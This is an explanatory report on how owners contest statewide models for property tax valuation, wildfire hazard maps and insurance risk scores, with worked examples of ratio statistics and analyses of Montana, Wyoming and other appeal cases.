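# Legal challenges to statewide predictive models for property values, natural hazards and insurance

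## How a statewide model becomes a decision about one property

Governments and insurers in the United States use statewide computer models to value homes for property tax, map where wildfire or flood is likely to do harm, and price insurance. Such a model assigns a figure or a class to every property it covers, including many that no official or insurance agent has visited for years. The result can affect the owner's tax bill, how they must build, their insurance premium, or whether an insurer will cover them. Owners, towns, states and consumer groups contest these results before assessors, appeal boards, insurance regulators, courts and legislatures.

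Most of the disputes concern mass appraisal, hazard maps or catastrophe models. To show how each works, this section uses an imaginary 1,800-square-foot timber house in the Colorado foothills. The house is thirty years old, has a porch and stands at the edge of a pine forest.

### Mass appraisal and the tax bill

An appraiser who values a single house for a mortgage usually visits it and compares it with a few recent sales. A tax office responsible for several hundred thousand houses cannot do this for each one, so it uses mass appraisal, valuing many properties at once with a common model, data set and date. The *Standard on Mass Appraisal of Real Property* (2025), published by the International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), the profession's main standard-setting body, divides the work into two steps. Assessors first specify the model by choosing the features that influence price,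 such as living area, construction quality, age, lot size and neighbourhood. They then calibrate it, using market data to estimate how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the price.

Some offices value houses with cost tables. The assessor looks up the cost of building the house today, subtracts depreciation for age and wear, and adds the value of the land. Wyoming supplies its counties with a cost-based system, and assessors adjust the results to fit local sales.

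Others use regression, a statistical method that fits a formula to past sales. *How Residential Property Is Valued*, from the Cook County Assessor's Office, gives a made-up example for the Chicago area in which each square foot adds $50, each year of age subtracts $500, and a porch adds $5,000. To value the imaginary house, the formula starts with a base amount for land and location, adds $90,000 for floor area, subtracts $15,000 for age and adds $5,000 for the porch.

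Cook County's real model is more complicated. According to Posit (2023), the Cook County Assessor's Office has since 2020 used LightGBM, a machine-learning program that adds up the results of many small decision trees, to value 1.5 million homes worth over $400 billion. Cook is a county, but it has more homes to value than Wyoming has people. Trees can pick up patterns that a simple formula misses, for instance that a second bathroom adds more value in one neighbourhood than in the next. As a result, the office has no fixed dollar amount per feature to print on a notice. It publishes its code and instructions for rerunning the model, so an outsider with the skill can check the result.

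The legal effect is a tax bill. If the model estimates the Colorado house's value at $600,000 and the tax is 1 per cent of that value, the owner owes $6,000 a year.

### Hazard maps and the building duty

A hazard map classifies land by the modelled likelihood and intensity of fire or flood, not by how well a building would withstand it. Wildfire maps generally start from a physical simulation of how fire would behave given the vegetation, slope and weather. For Oregon State University's *Oregon Statewide Wildfire Hazard Map*, which the state's legislature has since repealed, researchers simulated more than 10,000 plausible fire seasons, combined the yearly chance of burning with the expected flame length, and averaged the results over each tax lot. Arizona, California, New Mexico and Utah have also had hazard maps, and Washington is preparing one (Nesteroff, 2025, *Oregon Repeals Statewide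 Wildfire Hazard Map and Mitigation Requirements*).

Colorado's map has a narrower basis. The Colorado Division of Fire Prevention and Control's *The Adoption of Minimum Codes and Standards for Hardening Structures* (2025), the rule that gives the map its legal force, describes how it was made. The mapmakers began with a 2022 statewide layer of fire intensity, based mainly on vegetation but also on topography and weather. The state's code board considered the layer's 20-metre resolution too detailed for enforcement, so the mapmakers smoothed it and grouped the land into hexagons rated low, moderate or high. The map indicates how intensely a fire would burn if one occurred, but not how likely a fire is to start or whether it would spread from one building to another.

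The imaginary house might stand on bare gravel and still fall in a high-intensity hexagon because of the forest next door. This is deliberate, since wildfire hazard depends partly on a property's surroundings. A low classification brings Class 1 requirements for the building and its grounds, and a moderate or high one brings the stricter Class 2 requirements.

The code applies to new buildings and to significant additions, remodels and repairs, so the owner of an existing building does not have to change anything when the map takes effect. FireRescue1 gives the example of a hail-damaged roof, which the owner must replace entirely if more than 25 per cent of it needs repair and the old materials do not meet the new standard.

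### Catastrophe models and the premium

A catastrophe model is a simulation of many possible disasters that estimates insured losses and how often they occur. Insurers once relied on averages of past losses. Then in 1992 Hurricane Andrew caused $20 billion in insured losses and drove several companies into insolvency, and the industry turned to simulation. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of state insurance regulators, describes four parts in NAIC's *Catastrophe Models Property* (2025):

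- The hazard module holds a catalogue of simulated events, each with a strength, a path and an annual probability.
- The exposure module lists the insured buildings, with their locations, construction and policy terms.
- The vulnerability module contains damage functions, equations that turn a local intensity, such as wind speed, into expected damage for a given type of building.
- The financial module applies deductibles and limits to find what the insurer would pay.

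The Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025) rates the uncertainty in the damage module as high, because few disasters have happened under comparable conditions and many things affect how a building fares.

The model's main output for pricing is the average annual loss, which is the total insured loss across all simulated years divided by the number of years. Suppose the model simulates 10,000 years, fire reaches the imaginary house in 50 of them, and the average payout is $400,000. The average annual loss is then 50 × $400,000 ÷ 10,000, or $2,000. The insurer adds its expenses and profit to that amount. If fire reaches the house in 100 of the simulated years in the next version of the model, the average annual loss doubles, even though the house has not changed.

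Insurers often reduce the hazard to a risk score, a number or class that a model gives to one property. Some scores come from simulated losses, others from statistical or machine-learning models fitted to past claims or aerial photographs. Colorado's *House Bill 25-1182* (2025), in force since July 1, 2026, covers insurers that use wildfire scores to accept or refuse an applicant, to decline renewal, or to set or surcharge a premium. The owner of a property that scores 82 out of 100 might pay a surcharge at one company and get no offer from another that accepts scores only up to 80.

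The three results for the same house can differ. Suppose the owner clears the brush and installs a fire-resistant roof. This work is called mitigation because it lowers the expected damage. The assessor may raise the taxable value because the house is in better condition. The state's fire map stays the same, although a local authority may set up its own procedure for inspecting sites and reclassifying them. Under the Colorado statute, the insurer must account for verified mitigation in its models or prices, or give a discount for it.

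### Four things an owner can dispute

An objection to any of these results may concern a fact about the property, the model itself, how someone uses the model, or the law behind it. The kind of objection affects which forum can hear it.

| Object of challenge | Example for the imaginary house | Usual forum |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the property | The tax record lists 2,200 square feet instead of 1,800 | Informal review by the assessor or insurer, then an appeal board |
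| The model | The formula overprices floor area across the whole county | Appeal board and court for taxes; insurance regulator for prices and scores |
| The use made of the model | An insurer refuses renewal on the strength of a score designed for pricing | Insurance regulator, or a court |
| The law that requires it | A statute ties building duties to a fire map | Legislature, or a court if the constitution is at stake |

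The wrong floor area is an input error, meaning a wrong fact about a property fed into a model that may itself be sound. At $50 a square foot, the 400 nonexistent square feet add $20,000 to the value and $200 to the yearly tax. Measuring the house is enough to prove the error. Such mistakes are routine even in well-run offices. IAAO recommends that at least 95 per cent of entries be accurate for objective features, such as wall material or the number of bathrooms, and at least 90 per cent for matters of judgement, such as quality grade. An office that recorded ten objective features per house and only just met the 95 per cent target would average one wrong entry for every two houses.

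Now suppose the record is right, but the model values a square foot at $50 when buyers in the area pay only $40. This is a model error, a fault in the model's structure, assumptions or fitted values that affects every property treated the same way. The model overvalues the imaginary house by $18,000, nearly the same amount as before, and the owner's notice would look much the same. Measuring the house won't reveal this error, so the owner needs data on a good number of sales and someone who can analyse them.

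Informal review suits input errors. According to IAAO, staff should never simply tell an owner that "the computer" produced the appraisal. They should be able to produce the property record and sales or appraisals of similar homes, and an owner who is still dissatisfied should have a formal appeal beyond the assessor. In Colorado, an owner with evidence of mitigation appeals a wildfire score to the insurer. The insurer submits the model behind the score to the state's insurance commissioner as part of its rate filing, the documents it uses to justify its prices.

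Under Colorado's wildfire rule, only governing bodies such as city councils, county commissions and fire districts may petition the state board to modify the code, so an owner who wants a change has to persuade the local authority first.

Donahue (2026) reported in *Colorado Wildfire Resiliency Code update* that municipalities doubted they could meet the April 2026 deadline for adopting the code, and The New Falcon Herald described the state municipal league's objections to inaccuracies in the map. A bill introduced that March would have delayed adoption by a year. According to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1334* (2026), a House committee postponed the bill indefinitely on April 7, which effectively killed it.

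A legal dispute over property valuations may not concern the model at all. In June 2026 Wyoming's State Board of Equalization, which oversees property valuation, rejected a 4 per cent cap on property tax increases as unconstitutional. More than half of the state's residential value fell under the cap, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Tax Board Says 4% Cap On Property Tax Is Unconstitutional* (2026). The board considered the resulting tax burdens arbitrary and said it could not certify residential values, WyoFile (2026) reported. It objected to the legislature's changes to the valuations, which a better appraisal model would not have fixed.

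### Why statewide coverage matters

An error in a statewide model recurs wherever the same conditions do, whereas a private appraiser who misjudges a house harms one client. If mapmakers assign the wrong fuel type to irrigated pasture, every irrigated pasture in the state gets the wrong hazard class. In an assessment roll the size of Cook County's, a bias of 1 per cent amounts to about $4 billion of value. One correction to the model can fix the error for every property, but a hundred owners can win separate appeals without changing the formula.

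Statewide coverage also means that one body is responsible for the result, so a challenger at least knows whom to ask for the records. A revenue department prescribes the appraisal system, a code board adopts the fire map, and an insurance commissioner reviews an insurer's prices for the state, because each American state regulates insurance separately.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency draws flood maps and sets federal flood insurance rates for the whole country. These maps and rates belong with the statewide models because towns submit rival engineering studies to contest new maps, and a group of states led by Louisiana has sued over the rates.

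### Hearings and court review

Due process is the constitutional guarantee that government will not take a person's property without fair procedure, normally notice and a chance to be heard. Two Denver tax cases show who is entitled to a hearing. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), a local board had decided which owners should pay for paving a street and how much each owed. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the owners had a right to a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), state boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent, and an owner complained of having no chance to object. The Court found no violation. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they cannot all have a direct voice in it and are protected instead by their power, "immediate or remote, over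 those who make the rule".

Holmes admitted that the increase could be unjust to an owner whose property was already valued at its full worth. He answered that such an owner had already had the chance to appeal an individual valuation that was out of line with the rest.

A statewide model resembles both cases. The price per square foot applies to everybody, like the 40 per cent increase, while the mistaken floor area concerns a single owner on individual grounds, as in *Londoner*. On that reasoning, the Constitution protects a hearing about an input error more securely than one about a model error. The analogy is imperfect because neither case involved a formula that gives a different result for each lot. Due process also binds only governments, so a private insurer's customer has to rely on statutes, the contract and the regulator.

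When a dispute reaches court, the judge usually reviews the official body's decision rather than valuing the house or redrawing the map. Courts commonly uphold findings of fact that are supported by substantial evidence, meaning evidence a reasonable person could accept as adequate. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a case about disability benefits, the U.S. Supreme Court described this lenient standard as "more than a mere scintilla". It also held that an expert's refusal to hand over private survey data does not automatically disqualify the expert's testimony, which can make it harder to challenge a model whose data are secret.

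A court may also set aside an agency decision as arbitrary and capricious if the decision lacks a reasoned explanation or ignores relevant facts. This test is also deferential. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute over a railway's environmental review, Kavanaugh (2025) explained that the court need not agree with the agency's decision as long as it is reasonable and reasonably explained. State courts apply their own versions of both tests.

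For the imaginary house, this means that an appeal board that ignored the owner's floor plan without giving a reason could well lose in court. A board that relied on the correct record and an accepted method would probably win, even against an expert with a better model. Wyoming's chief justice wrote in a homeowner's tax case that the court's task "is not to determine which of various appraisal methods is best", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Wyoming Mass Appraisal System Wins Approval of State High Court* (2026). On questions of law, however, the court decides afresh and owes the board no deference, as Boomgaarden (2026) noted in the same case, *Johnston v. Ernst*. An owner who can show that an agency had no authority to use a model in a certain way may therefore have a stronger case than one who can show only that the model is inaccurate.

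## Accuracy on average and accuracy for one property

A tax office usually defends a mass appraisal with statistics showing that its values are close to sale prices overall, but an owner who appeals wants to know whether the value of one property is right. This difference matters in *Angland v. State of Montana, Department of Revenue* (2026), a Montana Tax Appeal Board case over the land under a small cabin.

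### How assessors test a model

Nobody can observe market value directly, so assessors compare their values with the prices of properties that sold, which they call a ratio study. IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2013) distinguishes the level of the values from their uniformity. Level is whether values are too high or too low overall, usually measured by the median ratio of assessed value to sale price. Uniformity is whether the office appraises properties at equal percentages of market value. If an office valued half its houses at 70 per cent of their price and half at 130 per cent, the average ratio would be exactly 100 per cent, but the tax roll would be very unfair to owners of the overvalued houses.

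The calculations are short:

- Sales ratio = appraised value ÷ sale price.
- Coefficient of dispersion (COD) = average distance of the ratios from the median ratio ÷ median ratio × 100.
- Price-related differential (PRD) = mean ratio ÷ weighted mean ratio. The weighted mean ratio is the total appraised value ÷ the total of the sale prices.

The COD measures scatter, and the PRD compares an office's valuations of expensive and cheap properties. Expensive properties count for more in the weighted mean, so if the office values them at a lower percentage of their price than cheap ones, the weighted mean drops below the plain mean and the PRD rises above 1.

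IAAO accepts a median ratio between 0.90 and 1.10 and a PRD between 0.98 and 1.03. Its COD range depends on the type of property. The Vermont Department of Taxes lists 5 to 15 for single-family houses in older or more varied areas, 5 to 10 in newer or more uniform ones, and 5 to 25 for vacant land. The ranges have a lower limit because very low scatter can be a sign of sales chasing, in which an assessor revalues the houses that have sold to match their prices. This produces an excellent COD but leaves the values of unsold houses unchanged.

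These standards are voluntary unless a state adopts them, as Indiana has in the Indiana Department of Local Government Finance's *Indiana Administrative Code*. IAAO is rewriting the standards, but the 2013 version remains the recommended guidance until the board of directors approves a new one, according to IAAO's *Ratio Studies Exposure Draft* (2025). IAAO's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that a third draft was still to come in July.

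Here is an invented sample of five houses.

| House | Sale price | Appraised value | Ratio | Distance from median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $250,000 | $260,000 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| B | $300,000 | $390,000 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| C | $400,000 | $400,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| D | $450,000 | $441,000 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| E | $600,000 | $570,000 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $2,061,000 | 5.27 | 0.41 |

The median ratio is 1.00. The distances average 0.41 ÷ 5 = 0.082, so the COD is 8.2. The mean ratio is 5.27 ÷ 5 = 1.054 and the weighted mean is 2,061,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 1.031, which makes the PRD 1.023. The model passes all three tests, but if the sale price is a fair guide, the owner of house B pays tax on $90,000 more than the house is worth, which adds $900 a year at a tax rate of 1 per cent.

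A larger sample would hide house B's error more thoroughly, since one such error among a hundred houses adds only about 0.3 to the COD. Analysts may also remove the house altogether. The Montana Department of Revenue's *Measuring the Quality of Reappraisal* (2025) discarded every ratio that lay outside the middle half of the sample by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. Among the five houses, the middle half runs from 0.98 to 1.04, so the upper limit is 1.13 and house B is discarded. The COD of the other four is 2.8.

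Trimming is reasonable because an extreme ratio often comes from a sale between relatives, a typing mistake or a house that changed between the appraisal and the sale. But it can also remove the sales of houses whose owners have the best grounds for complaint. The Montana analysts dropped 539 of 5,460 house sales, about one in ten, and the ratios they kept ranged from 0.71 to 1.28.

### The Anglands' lot

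Montana's Department of Revenue values property across the state and must appraise it at 100 per cent of market value. For the 2025 and 2026 tax years it estimated values as of January 1, 2024. Thomas and Carol Angland own a 648-square-foot house in the Castle Bar Cabin Sites, a gated subdivision in rural Meagher County. They accepted the value of the building and appealed only the value of the land.

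The Department's land model values a base lot of 10,000 square feet at about $97,000, or $9.69 a square foot, and subtracts $8.65 for each square foot below that size. The Department first listed the Anglands' lot as 9,583 square feet, 417 short of the base lot, so the model subtracted $3,607 and valued the lot at $93,393. At the informal review, the Anglands pointed to the recorded survey, which gave 9,425 square feet. This raised the shortfall to 575 square feet and the deduction to $4,974, which lowered the value to $92,026. The appeal system corrected the input error of 158 square feet, which had added $1,367 to the valuation, without a hearing.

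The Anglands wanted $58,906. They used two nearby sales, the Frasier property, a vacant lot about 300 feet away that sold for $100,000, and the Triangle property, which sold for $20,000. They averaged the two prices per square foot to get $6.25 and multiplied that by 9,425 square feet.

The Montana Tax Appeal Board rejected this method for two reasons. The $20,000 price came from a court order in a lawsuit, and Montana's rules do not treat such a transfer as an arm's-length sale, meaning a sale free of unusual personal influence or control. The owners had also averaged two sales without adjusting for size, location, amenities or anything else that affects price.

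The objection to the court-ordered sale is hard to answer, because nearly all of the reduction depended on that sale. The board did not give the areas of the two lots. If they were equal, an average of $6.25 a square foot implies that each was about 9,600 square feet and that the Frasier lot sold for $10.42 a square foot. At that rate the Anglands' lot would be worth about $98,000, more than the Department's figure.

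Averaging prices per square foot also causes problems when lots differ in size. The board had already seen this method in a lakefront case, which the law firm Crowley Fleck describes in *Assessing Montana Real Property Is Like Valuing a Cup of Coffee*, and it upheld the assessed value there too. In the small town of Belt, for example, the Department's model values a 10,000-square-foot lot at $56,500 and subtracts only 10 cents for each square foot below that size. It therefore values a 5,000-square-foot lot at $56,000, or $11.20 a square foot, compared with $5.65 for the larger lot. Buyers seem to pay for having a lot and care little about its size. An owner who applied the larger lot's price per square foot to the smaller one would cut its value by about half.

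The Department supported its own figure with test results. Its area manager testified that the land model had a COD of 7.89, a PRD of 1.01, a coefficient of variation (another measure of scatter) of 11.95 and a t-statistic of 1.6, and that all of these were acceptable. The board agreed that the model "reliably reflects market behavior" and upheld the $92,026 figure.

The published ruling does not show whether the Anglands had the data to test the model. At the hearing they raised problems with discovery, the procedure for obtaining documents from the other side. The board let them file a brief on this afterwards, which it received in two documents on March 30, 2026. Its decision quoted a statute under which the rules of discovery do not bind the board, but did not describe what the Anglands had asked for or rule on whether they should have had it. The Montana Tax Appeal Board's *Angland v.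 State of Montana, Department of Revenue* (2026), a companion decision of the same day on the couple's house in Great Falls, does not cover these points either.

### From the model to the lot

The Department's case amounts to a short argument:

1. The land model passes its statistical tests.
2. The model valued this lot, using the correct area.
3. So $92,026 is the lot's market value.

The conclusion also requires the premise that a model which passes its tests values every property correctly. The five houses show that this premise is false, and assessors know it. IAAO warns in its 2013 standard that nobody can use ratio statistics to judge the appraisal of an individual parcel. The May 2026 draft, IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026), repeats the warning.

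Reviewers for Larimer County, Colorado (2019) found that the county's models had relatively low CODs, yet the county received a very large number of appeals and made reductions in 67 per cent of them overall. The reviewers blamed a "disconnect" between building the models and applying them to the whole population of properties.

A weaker version of the argument, that the statistics count against a claim of very large error, is more reasonable. According to IAAO, more than half the ratios in a study generally fall within one COD of the median. If the Castle Bar model is as good as its statistics suggest, a typical lot valued at $92,026 would sell for within about $7,300 of that. For the Anglands' $58,906 to be right, the model would have had to overvalue their lot by 56 per cent, more than four times the standard deviation that the coefficient of variation implies. That could happen, but one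 would expect some visible reason, and the Anglands did not offer one. The statistics have little bearing on a claim of smaller error, such as that the lot is worth $85,000.

Even this version depends on the statistics being sound, and there are grounds for doubt.

The first concerns the number of sales. The board contrasted the owners' two sales with a model that "relies on many verified sales", but never said how many. It recorded that the Department had combined two neighbourhoods for lack of sales. One of the comparable lots, at Two Creeks, was outside the Anglands' neighbourhood and about three times the size of theirs, and the Department's modeller considered three miles a reasonable distance in a rural area. Pooling sales is a standard remedy for a small sample, and IAAO recommends it where the properties or the levels of appraisal are similar. But it makes the Anglands' value depend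 partly on what buyers pay elsewhere.

A COD based on few sales is uncertain. IAAO considers a sample of fewer than five close to useless, and in the 2026 draft it calls for confidence intervals (ranges that allow for sampling error) whenever a sample is small. The board did not mention any. The t-statistic of 1.6 is also below the figure of about 2 that statisticians commonly look for before ruling out chance. A t-statistic compares a fitted quantity with its margin of uncertainty, and the board did not explain which quantity it was referring to.

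In 2024 the Montana Supreme Court upheld a lakefront model with a 29-property sample, although the Department of Revenue had removed 17 verified sales as outliers, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Solem v. Department of Revenue* (2024). The court accepted that other appraisers might have chosen differently, but found that the Department had followed a consistent and recognised process. According to San Matteo Data Analytics' *2025 Property Assessment Study Yuma County* (2025), Colorado's auditors skip the statistical review of vacant land in any county with fewer than 1,200 vacant parcels, so nobody outside the assessor's office checks the land statistics in the places where models have the least data.

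### Testing a model on the sales that built it

A more serious doubt is whether the Department tested the Castle Bar model on the same sales it had used to fit it. Suppose an assessor has only two sales, an 8,000-square-foot lot for $80,000 and a 12,000-square-foot lot for $110,000. A straight line through both gives $7.50 for each extra square foot. When the line is tested on those two sales, both ratios are exactly 1.00, the COD is 0 and the PRD is 1.00, but only because a straight line can pass through any two points. If a 10,000-square-foot lot then sells for $120,000, the line predicts $95,000, a ratio of 0.79.

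The effect is weaker with more sales but never quite disappears, because fitting a model means choosing the numbers that bring it closest to those sales. The more numbers a modeller can adjust relative to the number of sales, the better the model scores on those sales and the less useful that score is for judging its accuracy on other properties. Statisticians call this overfitting. The Castle Bar model has one base rate for riverfront lots ($33.14 a square foot) and another for the rest, an adjustment for size, and corrections for the date of sale. Where a lot had a building on it, the Department also had to estimate the building's value and subtract it from the price.

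The usual solution is to test the model on sales that were not used to build it. In the 2026 draft, IAAO suggests holding some sales back or using sales from after the valuation date, adjusted for time. The Montana Department of Revenue took the second approach in its statewide study, using sales from the first half of 2024, none of which had gone into the models. The results for houses were good, with a median ratio of 98.8 per cent and a COD of 8.01. For 781 sales of vacant residential land, the COD was 21.48, and the PRD of 1.033 was slightly outside the accepted range.

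That land figure is nearly three times the 7.89 in the *Angland* case. The comparison is rough because a statewide sample mixes many markets, and scatter within one subdivision should be lower. But land is hard to value even in a single county. The Idaho State Tax Commission (2026) found a COD of 19.57 for vacant residential land in Ada County, from 133 sales. The Montana study also does not provide a local check on the Anglands' model, because it breaks down the results for houses in 25 counties with at least 30 valid sales, and Meagher County is not among them.

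Under the draft standard, 7.89 might count against the Department. IAAO proposes a range of 10 to 30 for vacant land in rural jurisdictions and would treat lower figures as suspect, possibly a sign of overfitting or an unrepresentative sample, unless the properties are unusually alike. These lots do not look unusually alike, since they range from under 10,000 to about 30,000 square feet and some have river frontage at more than three times the basic rate. This does not prove that the model is bad, but the board had weaker evidence than the statistics suggested because it pointed to no test on sales outside the model.

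### The Thuls' foundation

A model can also miss an unusual feature of a single property. *Thul v. State of Montana, Department of Revenue* (2026), which the Montana Tax Appeal Board issued twenty days after the *Angland* rulings, concerned an 1889 house in Belt. Robert Thul testified that the house was sinking and that its foundation, part stacked stone and part concrete slab, was cracked and sagging. The house also stands in a floodplain. Thul said an official had told him that any improvement would require raising it to about 43 inches above the ground. He produced a contractor's bid of $59,366 to lift the house and install a new foundation. The Department valued the property at $230,800, and the Thuls asked for a value of $105,369.

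The Department's software chose five comparable sales and adjusted each price for differences from the Thuls' house. It also produced a regression estimate of $242,211 and a weighted estimate of $241,894. Staff dropped the two highest and two lowest of these seven figures and averaged the remaining three, which were the two estimates and the fourth comparable sale. The average was $230,800, so the adjusted price of that sale must have been about $208,000, some $34,000 less than either estimate. Averaging the middle figures protects an owner against one unusual comparable, but it doesn't account for a defect that the software has no record of.

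The Department's appraiser explained that the Department makes no adjustment for stone foundations or floodplains, because sales in the area had not shown that buyers pay less for either. One of the five comparable houses was itself in the flood zone. The board found this persuasive. It also held that the contractor's bid alone could not show how much the defects reduced the market price, or that the comparable sales did not reflect the condition of the house.

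The board had a point about the size of the reduction. A buyer might not deduct the full cost of a repair from the price, and even deducting the full $59,366 would account for less than half of the reduction the Thuls requested, leaving the house valued at about $171,000.

The Department's evidence was weaker on whether the defects affected the property's value. Finding no price difference in a small town's sales does not show that none exists, because a handful of sales could easily miss a discount of 10 per cent. The appraiser's answer also compared stone foundations with concrete ones, while Thul was complaining about a broken foundation. The model could account for that damage only through the general condition rating, which the Department had set at "fair".

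The Thuls might have done better to challenge that rating than the model. If the house was really in poor condition, "fair" was an input error, and correcting it could have lowered the value without a dispute over statistics. But the Department had last visited in 2023 and did not inspect again because the Thuls had skipped the informal review and gone straight to the county appeal board.

In *Thul*, the PRD of the land model was 1.04, outside the range of 0.98 to 1.03 that the Department's own witness gave. The witness testified that 1.04 was acceptable for a rural area, and the board agreed that it did not undermine the model. A PRD above 1 suggests that the office overvalues cheaper properties relative to expensive ones. There is a reasonable argument for leniency, because the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Equity in Property Tax Assessments* (2024) points out that a few high-priced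 sales can produce the same figure by accident. But small samples make a good PRD unreliable too, and in *Angland* the board treated a PRD of 1.01 as evidence for the model. An owner gains nothing by checking the PRD if a good result supports the model and a bad one does not count against it.

### Uniformity as a legal duty

The Department can concede much of this and still defend its values, because accuracy is only one of its duties. Montana law also requires it to use standard methods and apply them uniformly to similar properties. In the companion case about the Great Falls house, the Montana Tax Appeal Board acknowledged that mass appraisal may produce values that differ from an owner's view of the market. But it held that the law limits the Department to mass appraisal when it values large numbers of properties.

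One argument for the rule is fairness. If the Anglands could replace the model with two sales they chose themselves, their neighbours would go on paying tax at $9.69 a square foot for much the same land, and everyone who had not appealed would bear the cost of the exception. The argument is especially strong when the disagreement is small. For the Great Falls house, the Department's figure was $342,000 and the owners' was $334,787, a difference of 2 per cent. Even a good model is typically off by more than that, so neither side could show that its figure was more accurate, but using the common method at least treats the neighbours alike.

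The argument is weaker when a property really is different. IAAO defines uniformity as appraisal at equal percentages of market value, and one formula applied to every property can produce very unequal percentages. In the five-house example, one model values house B at 130 per cent of its price and house C at 100 per cent. If a sinking foundation makes a house worth less than the model assumes, its owner pays tax on a larger share of its value than the neighbours pay on theirs. Correcting the value would then make appraisals more uniform as well as more accurate.

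The board sometimes departs from the Department's figure. It reduced the value of one lakefront lot by about $10,000 because the land was steep and a similar property nearby had recently sold, Law360 reported in *Mont. Tax Board Cuts Value Of Steep Lakeshore Property*. In *Leland*, a 2025 case, it adopted the average price per acre that a neighbour had paid for the surrounding land, according to Crowley Fleck's *Montana Tax Appeal Board Carves Out Middle Ground on Property Tax Appeal*. The board rejected similar arithmetic in *Angland*, but the prices in that case came from a court order.

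In both cases the board could cite actual purchases. The Thuls had photographs and a repair bid, which showed what was wrong with the house but not how much less a buyer would have paid for it. An independent appraisal as of January 1, 2024, or a few sales of houses with failing foundations, would have been direct evidence of that reduction.

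## Who has to prove that a valuation is wrong

Neither side in the *Thul* case had good evidence of what a buyer would pay for a house with a failing foundation, and the owners lost. Gaps in the evidence usually count against the owner because of the presumption of correctness, the rule that an official valuation stands unless the challenger brings credible evidence against it.

If nobody appears in court for a Minnesota owner contesting a valuation, a state statute requires the court to affirm the county's assessment, according to Minnesota Tax Court's *62 CV 25 2374 Order for Dismissal Buhl 42* (2026). In that case, nobody appeared for a company called Buhl 42, which was due in court in May 2026 to contest a valuation by Ramsey County.

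### How the burden shifts

Boomgaarden set out the sequence for an owner who does contest the value in *Johnston v. Ernst*, the Wyoming Supreme Court's decision of January 2026:

1. The official value stands at the start, because courts presume that officials used honest judgement and followed the rules.
2. The owner must bring credible evidence against it.
3. If the owner does so, the assessor must defend the valuation.
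4. The owner keeps the final burden of persuasion, and must prove that the assessor did not derive the value as the constitution and statutes require. The standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not.

Suppose these rules applied to the imaginary Colorado house and its owner contested the $600,000 valuation with an appraisal of $540,000. If the appraisal was credible, the assessor would have to respond. But if the board then found the two sides equally convincing, the owner would lose, because a preponderance of the evidence requires the owner's case to be more convincing than the assessor's.

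In a New York case published on FindLaw, the owner's appraisal overcame the presumption because it used "sound theory and objective data". The owner still lost because the evidence did not prove that the town had overvalued the property. Bloomberg Tax's *New York Appellate Court Upholds Denial of Taxpayer’s Property Tax Reduction Appeal* (2026) covers what appears to be the same dispute, over 322 acres. The court criticised the appraiser for the choice of comparable properties and for paying too little attention to recent sale prices.

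An owner may fail at the second step even with a professional appraisal. New York's highest court ruled against a condominium's managers because their appraisal lacked objective data to support its calculations, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Presumption of Validity of Town's Property Tax Assessment Not Rebutted* (2015).

States also differ over what the owner has to prove. Wyoming's final burden concerns how the assessor arrived at the value. In Indiana, the owner must show that the assessment is wrong and establish an alternative value. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *2025 Case Summaries* (2025) describes an Indiana court ruling that this value need not be exact and that proving an upper limit below the assessment is enough. For example, an owner who showed that a house assessed at $600,000 was worth no more than $560,000 would meet the burden without proving its exact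 value.

### Johnston's house

H. Kenneth Johnston II bought a house in Laramie County, Wyoming, for $365,000 in 2013. In March 2023 the county assessor valued it at $732,661, about twice that price.

The assessor used Wyoming's cost-based valuation software. She or he testified that the office starts each house at zero every January and enters building costs from a national manual, Marshall & Swift. It then adjusts the depreciated cost by a ratio based on sales in the neighbourhood. If houses there had sold for 10 per cent more than their depreciated cost, the ratio would raise the values by 10 per cent.

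Johnston met the assessor in April and argued that the value should be the 2013 purchase price. The office refused because an old price did not show that its figure was inaccurate. Johnston then appealed to the county board of equalization, which hears valuation disputes. The assessor reviewed the house again while the appeal was pending. "We are a mass appraisal state, so we're doing masses," the assessor told the board, explaining that a house gets a closer look when its owner objects.

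The office had graded the quality of the house "good plus". After considering the neighbourhood and the quality of its homes, the assessor lowered the grade to "good", which cut the value by $61,196 to $671,465. In making that change the assessor overlooked the hardboard siding, and correcting the omission added $3,000, for a total of $674,465. (The board's decision gives $674,249.)

At the hearing in June, Johnston presented a list of 2022 neighbourhood sales supplied by the assessor and a realtor's report. The sale prices ranged from $430,000 to $871,000. The realtor estimated that Johnston's house was worth between $613,100 and $616,100, and Johnston asked the board to adopt that estimate. The board upheld the assessor's figure and called the record "void of any credible evidence" for any other value.

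The case took another two and a half years. Johnston had appealed the March valuation but not the amended ones, so the State Board of Equalization sent the case back to the county board, which let Johnston file again on the same evidence. The State Board, a district court and the Supreme Court then upheld the valuation. Johnston, who had no lawyer in the Supreme Court, also complained that the assessor's exhibits had arrived 27 days before the hearing instead of 30. The court saw no reason to exclude them, because Johnston did not claim the delay had done any harm.

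### Why the realtor's estimate failed

The Supreme Court understood Johnston to argue that neighbourhood sales should determine the value, and rejected that argument on legal grounds, without finding that the realtor had misjudged the price. Wyoming's constitution requires uniform valuation, and under the revenue department's rules assessors must use the state's software, which includes sale prices as one factor. Boomgaarden wrote that Johnston had cited no authority that required, or even allowed, sales to be the only factor.

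A Wyoming owner ultimately has to prove what the assessor did wrong. Johnston had a lower figure but never alleged that the assessor had made an error, such as entering wrong facts about the house or misusing the software.

The report's range was only $3,000 wide, about half a per cent of the value, which is implausibly precise for a house in a neighbourhood with such varied prices. A full appraisal that showed each comparable sale and the adjustments made to it would have been harder to dismiss. Wyoming's rules also make an exception to the use of the software where a narrative appraisal (a detailed written valuation of one property) is used instead. The court quoted the exception but did not discuss whether an owner can insist on it.

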